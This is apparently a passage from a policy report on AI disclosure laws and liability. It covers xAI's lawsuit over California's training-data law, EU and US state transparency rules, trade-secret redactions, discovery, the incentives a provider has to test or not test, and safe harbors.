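xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it posted a short summary, which it said revealed no trade secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law during the lawsuit. To get one, it had to show, among other things, that it was likely to win.

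The company's first argument relies on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. *Monsanto* established that trade secrets can be property of this kind. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, and the Court held that disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. It found no taking for data submitted earlier, when there was no such guarantee, or later, when the statute gave companies notice that the government might disclose their data.

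xAI claims two kinds of taking. A "per se" taking is an outright appropriation, as when the state builds a road across someone's land. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won such a claim over a trade secret. The doctrine also fits awkwardly, because California would destroy the secret and not acquire it for itself. The state can add that disclosure is merely a condition of selling in California. That reply is weaker for models released before the law existed, since their developers can no longer decide to stay out.

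The other kind is a regulatory taking, in which a rule interferes so much with property that the government must pay. Courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about building above Grand Central Terminal in New York:

1. The economic damage to the owner. xAI says that the summary would give competitors "a roadmap". Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would do much harm, although outsiders can't be sure without seeing the secrets.
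2. The character of the government's action, including its public purpose. xAI argues that consumers care how a model performs and have little use for technical facts about its data. Hattingh replies that dates can show where a model's knowledge is out of date, and that sources help researchers judge bias, deliberate tampering with the data, and whether a model has already seen the questions in a test. Hattingh also concedes that disclosure to regulators alone might meet some of these needs.
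3. The owner's reasonable expectations when it invested. xAI says it relied on a long tradition of protecting trade secrets, and learned of the proposed rules only a year after starting business. But California already required makers of cleaning products, cookware and pesticides to disclose ingredients or chemicals, and nobody had promised that facts about training data would stay secret.

*Monsanto* weakens xAI's case most on the third factor. Monsanto had an explicit promise from the government for the data on which it won, while xAI has only the general law of trade secrets. xAI cites a more favorable precedent, *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity. Such a list is much closer to a recipe than a statement like "we used public web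 pages."

Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction on March 4, 2026. He accepted that xAI had standing, meaning enough at stake to sue, because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found xAI's description of its trade secrets too abstract. Courts in the western states require a company to describe a secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field. PPC Land reports that xAI acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and didn't allege that its own were unique, unusually large or distinctively cleaned.

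The judge said that facts about datasets might be trade secrets, and xAI can return with evidence. It wouldn't have to reveal its secrets to the public to prove them, because courts can receive such evidence under seal, which is a form of confidential disclosure.

### The speech claim and the appeal

xAI's other main argument is that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the courts review the law. Under "strict scrutiny", which xAI wants, California would need a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it, and few laws survive that. Under an intermediate test for commercial speech, named after the *Central Hudson* case, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer*, applies to purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

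Judge Bernal chose the intermediate test. He reasoned that the summaries inform people who are deciding whether to use a product, such as a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use such information. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that the summaries do little to help consumers or that the law requires more than it needs to. He also rejected, for now, a claim that the law is too vague, noting that xAI itself used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint.

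xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) summarises its main complaint: the judge had accepted that "consumer curiosity" is not a sufficient interest, then relied on speculation that California might later prove a better one. California argued in July that the law asks only for high-level facts and that xAI hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In its reply brief in September, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect.

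Several outside groups supported the state. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for relaxed review of laws that require accurate information about commercial products. AI researchers told the court that undisclosed training data can contain personal information and leaked test questions, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). The case also matters to buyers, because employers who use AI hiring tools can't assess their own legal exposure without some information about the training data, as Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* points out.

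The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a fair question because the law's list of topics is open-ended. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by November 28. Companies must still post their summaries. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and the lower court has paused the rest of the lawsuit until the appeal ends.

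The court's reasoning could matter more than the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling on speech could endanger safety disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, while a ruling on takings or vagueness would threaten them less. New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit, so federal courts there could decline to follow its ruling. One of the state's supporters told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". The Ninth Circuit has recently been willing to judge disclosure requirements separately. In November it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure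 Requirements*. It could similarly allow required disclosure on some of the 12 topics in AB 2013 and block it on others.

### The summaries that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published

The summaries suggest that less is at stake than either side claims, at the level of detail companies have chosen so far. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together. It lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. A reader can't tell from this which data went into which model. xAI's summary also lists broad categories, such as public internet data and material from third parties.

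Shen and colleagues found that Anthropic's summary is more detailed than OpenAI's, but Hattingh thinks facts as general as those in either summary would very rarely qualify as trade secrets.

If summaries like these satisfy AB 2013, xAI has already done roughly what the law requires and has lost nothing. If they don't, OpenAI may be breaking the law too, and xAI's fears about disclosing its sources become more realistic. No court has yet decided how much detail "high-level" requires. An evaluator can use the summaries to phrase a follow-up question, such as whether patient records were among the "data from partners", but can't rely on them to answer it.

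### Who gets what under the European and state laws

Under the EU's AI Act, officials can see much more than the public can. A provider of a general model must keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, data and tests, and must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. If the documents aren't enough, or if there are signs of serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Everyone who receives information under the act must protect trade secrets.

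The public gets a summary of the training content, which must follow an official template. The template requires larger companies to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. That is more disclosure than AB 2013 has so far produced. Companies that build products on the model get separate documents about its abilities and limits. A hospital's vendor should therefore have some of the information the hospital wants, and the hospital can ask for it.

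Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories with the most advanced models send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries only to the extent that this helps assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

Three American states instead require developers to publish their safety documents but let them remove what they consider secret. California's SB 53 came first, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. All three deal with "catastrophic" risks from the most advanced models, so they offer little to someone buying hospital or hiring software. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's main duties now fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the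 same threshold as California's.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the public gets | What others get | Treatment of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general models | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Summary of training content | AI Office: technical documentation, and access for evaluations. Companies building on the model: its abilities and limits | Officials must keep secrets confidential; the public summary can omit technical detail |
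| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Summaries of safety framework and model reports, where they help to address serious risks | AI Office: full versions | The company may remove sensitive commercial information from public versions |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed by the 2026 amendments: December 2027 for uses such as hiring, August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | Entry in an EU database for many systems | Buyer: instructions, including accuracy. Authorities: technical documentation and, in limited cases, source code | Officials must keep secrets confidential |
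| California AB 2013 | In force since January 2026; under challenge | Summary of training data | Nothing further | No exception |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | State emergency office: incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The developer redacts, explains why, and keeps the original for five years |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Safety framework and model reports | State officials: disclosure statements, risk assessments and incident reports | The developer may withhold trade secrets |
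| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | Auditor: all necessary materials. State: risk assessments, incident reports and the redacted audit | The developer redacts, explains why, and keeps the original |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so the details may still change.

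Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, with a law signed in July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), each large developer will have to hire an independent auditor every year to report whether the developer followed its own safety framework, how it could improve, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor therefore checks compliance with rules the developer wrote, and the law doesn't require a separate judgment on whether the model is safe.

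Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois officials must also identify any federal rules at least as strict, so that a developer can comply with those instead.

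No such federal audit rule existed when Illinois acted. Two members of Congress, one from each party, had released a discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has passed SB 384, which only directs officials to study a system of independent verifiers.

### The argument over exceptions for secrets

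A trade-secret exception can protect companies from the losses that publication may cause. A company that spends years finding a better way to train models may have no patent on it, and once the method is public, competitors can copy it without paying for it. If companies expect this, they have less reason to do the research, or they may leave the market. An exception also protects the disclosure law itself. LawAI, a legal research organisation, calls such provisions a "safety valve" that can reduce a state's exposure to takings claims, but says they may undercut some of the law's aims.

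Experience with AB 2013 also suggests that leaving out a trade-secret exception doesn't produce more detail. Developers with no right to redact have written disclosures so general that they contain nothing to redact. Readers of a redacted report can at least see that something is missing and ask about it.

The argument against these secrecy protections is that the provider decides what counts as secret, and often nobody else is entitled to check. In Illinois, the developer redacts the auditor's report before sending it to the state, and DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted version. If an auditor found that a developer had ignored one of its own safety thresholds, the developer could black out the passage on the ground that the threshold is secret. It would have to describe and justify the redaction in the published report, but only "to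 the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so the same claim of secrecy can also shorten the explanation.

The attorney general might still get the original through an investigation, since the developer must keep it while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. But officials would first need a reason to investigate, which the missing passage might have given them.

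The European approach avoids this problem by sending the full documents to officials who must keep them confidential. But the public has to trust that the officials read the documents and act on them, and an office that holds many companies' secrets is an attractive target for thieves. Researchers and buyers outside the government may also learn less than they would from a redacted report.

An exception for secrets is easiest to defend when someone independent has seen what the provider removed. METR, for example, read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report and stated publicly that the redactions were justified. Illinois could get much of the same benefit with little extra work by having the auditor, who has already seen everything, state whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's view.

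### Sorting a refusal

When a provider refuses a request because of trade secrets, the evaluator can ask who outside the company already knows the information, what a competitor could do with it, and what the company has done to protect it. The answers should show whether the information is secret and valuable, secret but merely embarrassing, or not secret.

Suppose a hospital is considering software that drafts discharge letters, and the vendor refuses to name the general model inside it. The hospital then finds the name on the vendor's public list of subcontractors. Because the name is already public, it is not secret, and the hospital should ask the vendor to confirm it in writing, with the version number, without agreeing to confidentiality in return. Before negotiating, evaluators should look for public copies of the information they want in sources such as court filings, patents, research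 papers and the vendor's answers to other customers.

The vendor also refuses to say how many letters contained a serious error last year. Few outsiders know the number, but a competitor could do almost nothing with it. The hospital should ask for the number, the definition of a serious error and the total number of letters, and offer to keep the answer confidential. The vendor would then have only a weak argument that disclosure would help competitors. If it still refuses, the hospital can reasonably assume that the number is high or that the vendor has never counted, though the vendor may instead fear lawsuits.

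Finally, the vendor won't hand over its system prompt and the letters it used to adapt the model. If it has guarded them and they took months of work, they are probably secret and valuable. The hospital should then ask for the information it needs instead of the material itself, so that competitors get nothing to copy. If it is worried that the software leaves out uncertain diagnoses, it can ask whether the prompt contains such an instruction, have one named expert read the prompt under a duty of confidence, or test the software on old cases with uncertain diagnoses.

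Many documents contain more than one kind of information. An incident report, for example, may include both a secret design and a detail that is embarrassing but harmless. The evaluator can then ask for a copy that omits only the secret passages and gives a short reason for each omission, as Illinois will require of published audits. If a redaction protects a patient's privacy or conceals an unrepaired security flaw, the evaluator should accept it and ask for the rest of the document.

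An evaluator who can't see the withheld information will sometimes misjudge whether it is a trade secret or merely embarrassing. The evaluator should therefore ask the provider to describe the secret precisely enough to distinguish it from common knowledge in the field, as Judge Bernal expected of xAI. If doubt remains, the evaluator should treat the information as secret and ask to see it in confidence. If it turns out to be merely embarrassing, the only loss is that the evaluator can't publish it.

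## How liability affects what a provider tests and discloses

Confidential disclosure protects a provider less from lawsuits than from competitors. A non-disclosure agreement can preserve a trade secret, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering the provider or the evaluator to hand over the same document. Fear of lawsuits can also discourage a provider from running a test at all, because a court can't order it to produce results it never had.

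### How a test result becomes evidence

Suppose an engineer at an X-ray software vendor finds that the software misses wrist fractures in children twice as often as in adults, and reports this by email. A manager puts off the fix until the next release. Meanwhile, a hospital sends a child home with an untreated fracture, and the parents sue the vendor.

In an American court, the parents would usually have to show that the vendor was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. The email shows what the vendor knew and when. Without it, the parents would need experts to argue about what a careful vendor would have discovered. Knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Ford's own crash tests helped persuade a California jury to award $125 million in punitive damages in a 1978 case about the Pinto, a car whose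 fuel tank could burst in a rear-end collision. The judge reduced the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

The parents would get the email through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can make the other hand over documents. In federal courts, a request must be relevant to the dispute and proportionate to the needs of the case. Once the vendor expects a lawsuit, it must keep relevant documents, and a judge can punish it for destroying them.

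Some companies have their lawyers commission sensitive tests, hoping that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, will cover the results, but it doesn't always. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One hired a security firm to investigate under its lawyers' direction. A court made the bank give the report to the customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Where privilege does apply, showing the document to an outside evaluator usually forfeits it, even under a non-disclosure agreement, so a vendor may have a sound legal reason to refuse to share it. But privilege generally doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the evaluator can still ask how often the product fails.

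A published risk report can also help a plaintiff. Courts generally don't hold a company liable for injuries it couldn't have foreseen. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that serious misuse of AI models is easier to call foreseeable when AI companies have acknowledged that it could happen. They also explain that courts treat a failure to follow the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. Once most providers test for a danger, a provider with no test record therefore looks careless. Test records are most damaging to a provider that found a danger and didn't fix it, since a provider that repaired its product can use them as evidence of care.

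### How a claim becomes a misrepresentation

A provider can be liable for a false statement even if its product has injured nobody. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. On October 14, 2026, it demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency wants records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency could then compare what the companies told customers with what their records show.

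The FTC's investigation began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) cites a spokesperson who said people at other AI companies had received such demands. The agency uses these demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, so they don't establish that either company deceived anyone.

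At least eight states have gone further and sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, seven of them on the day the FTC sent its first demands. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) describes a long list of allegations, including that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety. OpenAI replies that it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them. If the cases reach trial, the company's internal test records will probably be important evidence of whether the testing was adequate.

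Securities law punishes false statements to investors and also requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose serious risks. Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares, warned that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. In 2024 two smaller companies, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

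Vendors that sell to the US government also risk liability under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance, so a vendor can't protect itself by avoiding the facts. In 2025 a research company affiliated with Georgia Tech paid $875,000 to settle a case in which the government alleged, among other things, that the company had submitted a false cybersecurity score to the Defense Department.

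Like the Pieces case, these laws give providers a reason to be vague, because courts usually treat a phrase like "industry-leading safety" as sales talk that nobody should rely on.

### Training data and copyright suits

In 2023 Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its data sources. Authors cited this when they sued Meta that July. Cen, Ismael and Zheng report in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that Meta said it withheld Llama 2's data mixture for competitive reasons, while the plaintiffs alleged that it wanted to avoid scrutiny by the people whose work it had copied. Meta may have had both reasons.

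Facts about a model's training data can cost its provider a great deal of money. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. But disclosure doesn't always lead to a loss. Meta won the main part of its case that year, when a judge held that training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, largely because they had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. Secrecy doesn't make a provider safe either, since copyright holders who suspect copying can sue anyway and seek a list of the training data in discovery.

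### When it pays a provider not to test

A simple model shows how liability can discourage testing. A product has a 30% chance of containing a defect. If the provider doesn't fix the defect, there is a 5% chance that a court will order it to pay $10 million. Fixing the defect costs $1 million and reduces that chance to 1%. Assume that testing is free and always finds the defect, and that the provider considers only these costs when deciding whether to test.

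If the provider doesn't test, its expected cost is 0.30 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $0.15 million. If it tests and fixes any defect, its expected cost is 0.30 × ($1 million + 0.01 × $10 million), or $0.33 million, so not testing saves it $0.18 million on average.

The provider could also test and ignore the result. How courts treat that choice, compared with never testing, makes a large difference.

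| Expected cost to the provider | Always $10 million | $40 million for ignoring a known defect | $40 million for ignoring a defect or failing to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $0.15 million | $0.15 million | $0.60 million |
| Tests and ignores the defect | $0.15 million | $0.60 million | $0.60 million |
| Tests and fixes the defect | $0.33 million | $0.33 million | $0.33 million |

If courts punish only known defects, as in the middle column, ignoring a test result is expensive for the provider, but not testing is still its cheapest choice. To change that, courts must also punish the failure to test, with a judgment of more than $22 million, because 0.30 × 0.05 × $22 million equals the $0.33 million cost of testing and fixing. With a $40 million judgment, the provider would test even if the test cost up to $0.27 million.

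Heavier penalties don't give a company more reason to test if it can't pay them. A small vendor with only $15 million can't lose more than that, so the expected cost of not testing is at most $225,000, which is still less than the cost of testing. Van der Merwe and colleagues make the same point about catastrophes, where the damage could exceed the assets of even a very large company.

The provider's savings may also be much smaller than the harm to patients. Suppose the unfixed defect actually has a 25% chance of causing $10 million of harm, but only one case in five leads to a judgment, because most victims never learn that software was involved. A repair reduces the chance of harm to 5%. Without testing, the expected harm is $0.75 million. With testing, the expected cost of repairs and remaining harm is $0.45 million. The test would therefore save society $0.30 million, before subtracting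 the $0.18 million the provider pays for it. In 1998, the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell proposed that courts make up for harms that escape judgment by multiplying damages, here by five. Making justified lawsuits easier to win would have a similar effect.

Rules that require disclosure but not testing can also backfire. Polinsky and Shavell showed in a 2012 model that companies may investigate their products less if they must publish whatever they find, because they can't withhold bad results. The model leaves out reasons to test that have nothing to do with courts. For example, an evaluator who makes test results a condition of purchase can lead a provider to test without any change in the law.

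### Duties to warn and insurers' demands

An American manufacturer that knows or should know of a danger in its product must generally warn users, and in many states this duty continues after the sale. Medical device makers must also report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration, usually within 30 days.

Duties to report security problems are newer. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of most digital products to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The reports go to authorities, so a hospital may not see them. Medical devices have separate rules. In October, the Trump administration announced that AI companies must report and remedy incidents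 immediately, according to Curi.

Insurers can ask for information that a provider would never publish. If a provider gives false answers when it applies for insurance, the insurer may refuse to pay. British law also requires a business to disclose important facts that a reasonable search would have revealed, even if it didn't know them. But insurance can weaken a provider's reason to test, because the insurer pays the judgment. An insurer can restore that reason by charging less for tested products. With a $40 million penalty for not testing, repairs in the example would reduce the insurer's expected payout from $600,000 to $30,000, so it could offer a discount larger than the $300,000 that repairs cost on average.

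### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes lawsuits easier to win. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, a date corrected from December 9 in the original text (European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024). Products already on the market by then generally stay under the old rules unless someone modifies them substantially.

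Software now counts as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Injured people must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a vendor builds its product on another company's general model and a defect in that model causes the damage, the injured person can sue the model's provider as well as the vendor.

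The directive helps claimants prove their case. If they show that their claim is plausible, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and can keep them confidential during and after the case. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

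Another presumption, particularly relevant to AI, applies when claimants face excessive difficulty in proving their case even after disclosure, for example because the technology is too complex. They then need to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A provider that never tested has no results to disclose, so the penalty for withholding evidence doesn't punish it for failing to test. But it gains little from not knowing about a defect, because it can escape liability only if nobody could have discovered the defect, which depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what the provider knew. In the testing example, the directive mainly raises the 5% chance of a judgment. If that chance exceeds 11% and the chance after a repair stays at 1%, testing and fixing is cheaper even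 without a higher penalty.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. It therefore helps a patient injured by hospital software, but not the hospital or a job applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that could have helped with some of those claims, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. European lawmakers were still divided in October over whether to revive such rules, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

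Each member state must also write the directive into its own law by December 9. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), but Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many states were making no progress and that the published drafts already differed from one another. People generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian patient might have to rely on the old law, with the judge reading it as closely to the directive as its wording allows.

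### Why claimants struggle to get evidence

American claimants don't have presumptions like the directive's. Cen and colleagues studied disputes over AI and older automated systems and found that many ended before a court reached the main question. They describe a catch-22 in which a claimant needs evidence to justify a request for access but needs access to get the evidence. They call the result the "privatization of proof", meaning that companies' control over evidence gives them power over a case that the court should have.

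Companies often argue that a general description of their system is enough and that a claimant doesn't need access to it. In a 2015 California case, a court refused to let a defendant inspect the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures, partly because the company had published its method. A New Jersey court allowed such an inspection in 2021. The defence had cited a similar program whose code discarded some data, an undocumented step that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven validation studies offered to show it was reliable.

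UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, has argued that its software only guides the doctors who decide on patients' care. Patients allege that the software overruled doctors, and cite an error rate of about 90%. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and few patients appeal, so it can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions. The court let the breach of contract claim proceed because UnitedHealth had promised in its own documents that doctors would make the decisions.

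Providers also object that producing evidence is burdensome or risky. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and OpenAI gave the newspaper's lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data. The lawyers spent more than 150 hours searching, but much of their work was then lost. The newspaper blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed the way the lawyers had used the system. The newspaper and other publishers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements about copying, which OpenAI called unreasonable. Under a later arrangement, OpenAI searches for web addresses and six-word sequences from the articles, a method that can miss paraphrases, especially on other websites. OpenAI also cited users' privacy in resisting demands for chat logs, but in late 2025 it failed to withhold 20 million anonymised conversations. Through the lawsuit, the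 publishers have won access to more evidence than most outside evaluators could get by asking.

Cen and colleagues identify seven things that a company usually has and a claimant lacks: the model, data, documentation, records of use, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. Because one can often replace another, they propose a three-part test for courts:

1. The claimant can't prove the claim now, but could with the company's level of access.
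2. The benefit of the requested access, divided by its risk to the company, is at least as high as the same ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce what the claimant complains of. The benefit is what the claimant would otherwise spend to get equivalent access.
3. The company may offer a safer substitute if it serves the same purpose and doesn't lower that ratio.

The second part can give odd results. Suppose a patient could prove a claim with supervised tests that would cost $100,000 to replicate and pose a $10,000 risk to the provider, a ratio of 10. The patient asks for the model's weights instead. The weights would cost $50 million to replicate and carry a 1% chance of a $200 million leak, an expected loss of $2 million, so the ratio is 25. The request passes, even though the supervised tests would be enough. Read literally, the third part then prevents the provider from offering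 those tests, because their ratio is lower. The overall test would work better if it measured the benefit by how much the access helps prove the claim rather than by replication cost.

The paper's cases can't show how often companies succeed in blocking evidence, because they were chosen to illustrate the problem and several concern criminal trials or immigration. Outsiders may learn little even from successful lawsuits, since courts often seal technical evidence and, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, the vast majority of viable injury claims settle before judgment. Still, complaints and rulings sometimes quote internal documents.

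### The evaluator's own legal risks

Evaluators can also become liable because of what they learn. If a hospital reads a report that its software misses fractures in children, and still uses it on children without extra checks, the hospital has created evidence against itself. An employer takes a similar risk when an audit shows that its hiring tool favours men. Before asking for such information, a buyer should decide who will act on it.

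People who test a product without the provider's permission also risk losing their accounts or being sued for breach of contract, because terms of service often forbid users to bypass safeguards or collect data automatically. In 2023 X, the social media company, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had collected posts for reports on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, but the group still had to pay for a defence.

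The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. In 2020 a federal judge held that researchers who planned to use fake accounts to test hiring websites for discrimination wouldn't commit a crime by breaching the sites' terms. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the act, so people who are entitled to see information don't break the law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't bind private companies, and someone testing a model for racial bias may not count as a security researcher.

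Copyright law can restrict testing because it forbids breaking the technical locks on protected software. In 2024 US officials refused to exempt research on bias and other harms in generative AI from this rule, reasoning that the researchers' main obstacles were companies' terms and account bans rather than the law. An evaluator who publishes long passages a model has memorised could also infringe the original author's copyright.

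Auditors and certifiers can be liable for careless work, though courts disagree about who may sue them. The client can sue under the contract, but American courts often limit claims by others to people whom the auditor expected to rely on the report. In one exception, a California court in 1969 let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the magazine *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

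A European case is closer to AI certification. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that such a body has no general duty to inspect the implants, but must act on signs that something is wrong. French appeal courts later found TÜV negligent, while German courts rejected similar claims. A body that certifies an AI vendor's management system without testing the product could face the same dispute. An auditor can reduce this risk by stating exactly what the audit covered, which also helps readers.

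### Safe harbors for researchers, auditors and providers

A safe harbor protects people from legal action if they meet stated conditions. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) reports that few commenters discussed safe harbors. A number of those who did wanted to protect researchers, and perhaps some auditors, who evaluate AI in good faith. Some doubted that AI companies should get similar protection for harm caused by their systems.

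Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that providers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws, and not to close their accounts. The second promise matters because a researcher without an account can't finish the work, even if nobody sues. These promises would burden providers little, but they wouldn't bind prosecutors or copyright owners. If a provider alone decides who acted in good faith, it can also exclude its critics. An independent reviewer could make that decision instead.

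A safe harbor might protect auditors from liability if they follow a published standard and state the limits of their work. This could be justified because nobody yet knows how to test reliably for some dangers. The Future Society, a non-profit, told NTIA that full liability for auditors would rest on the false assumption that they can audit for novel risks. It preferred to share liability among developers, auditors and the companies that use AI. However, an auditor who faces no liability may be careless, especially if the audited company pays for the audit. The protection should therefore not cover an auditor who claims to have checked something but didn't.

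Safe harbors for audited providers are the most disputed approach. Supporters argue that a provider is more willing to look for defects if the results can't ruin the company. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defense if they discover their own violations of it through testing. Only the state can enforce that law, so the defense doesn't stop injured people from suing under other laws.

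Broader protection from liability can leave injured people without compensation. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that a man whose heart catheter had burst couldn't sue its maker under state law over the design, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device under its strictest procedure. Most AI medical devices reach the market through a less strict procedure that gives their makers less protection from lawsuits. If passing an audit protected AI providers as the strictest approval protected the catheter's maker, injured people would bear the cost of auditors' mistakes.

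The testing model suggests that this sacrifice may also achieve little. If a provider that tested and fixed its product were immune from lawsuits, its expected cost would fall only from $0.33 million to $0.30 million. Not testing would still cost $0.15 million, so the provider still wouldn't test unless courts also punished it for not testing. Immunity is worth more to a provider when a large risk remains after the repair, but victims also lose the most from immunity in that case.

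Under a narrower safe harbor, a provider that tests its product and promptly fixes the problems it finds could avoid punitive damages but would still have to compensate the people it injures. Another approach keeps some records out of court rather than limiting damages. In a lawsuit over an American plane crash, for example, neither side can use the official investigators' conclusions about the cause, but both can use the facts in their reports. A similar rule for AI could keep a provider's internal analysis out of court but leave its error rates and incident records available to victims.

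## Agreeing the terms of access

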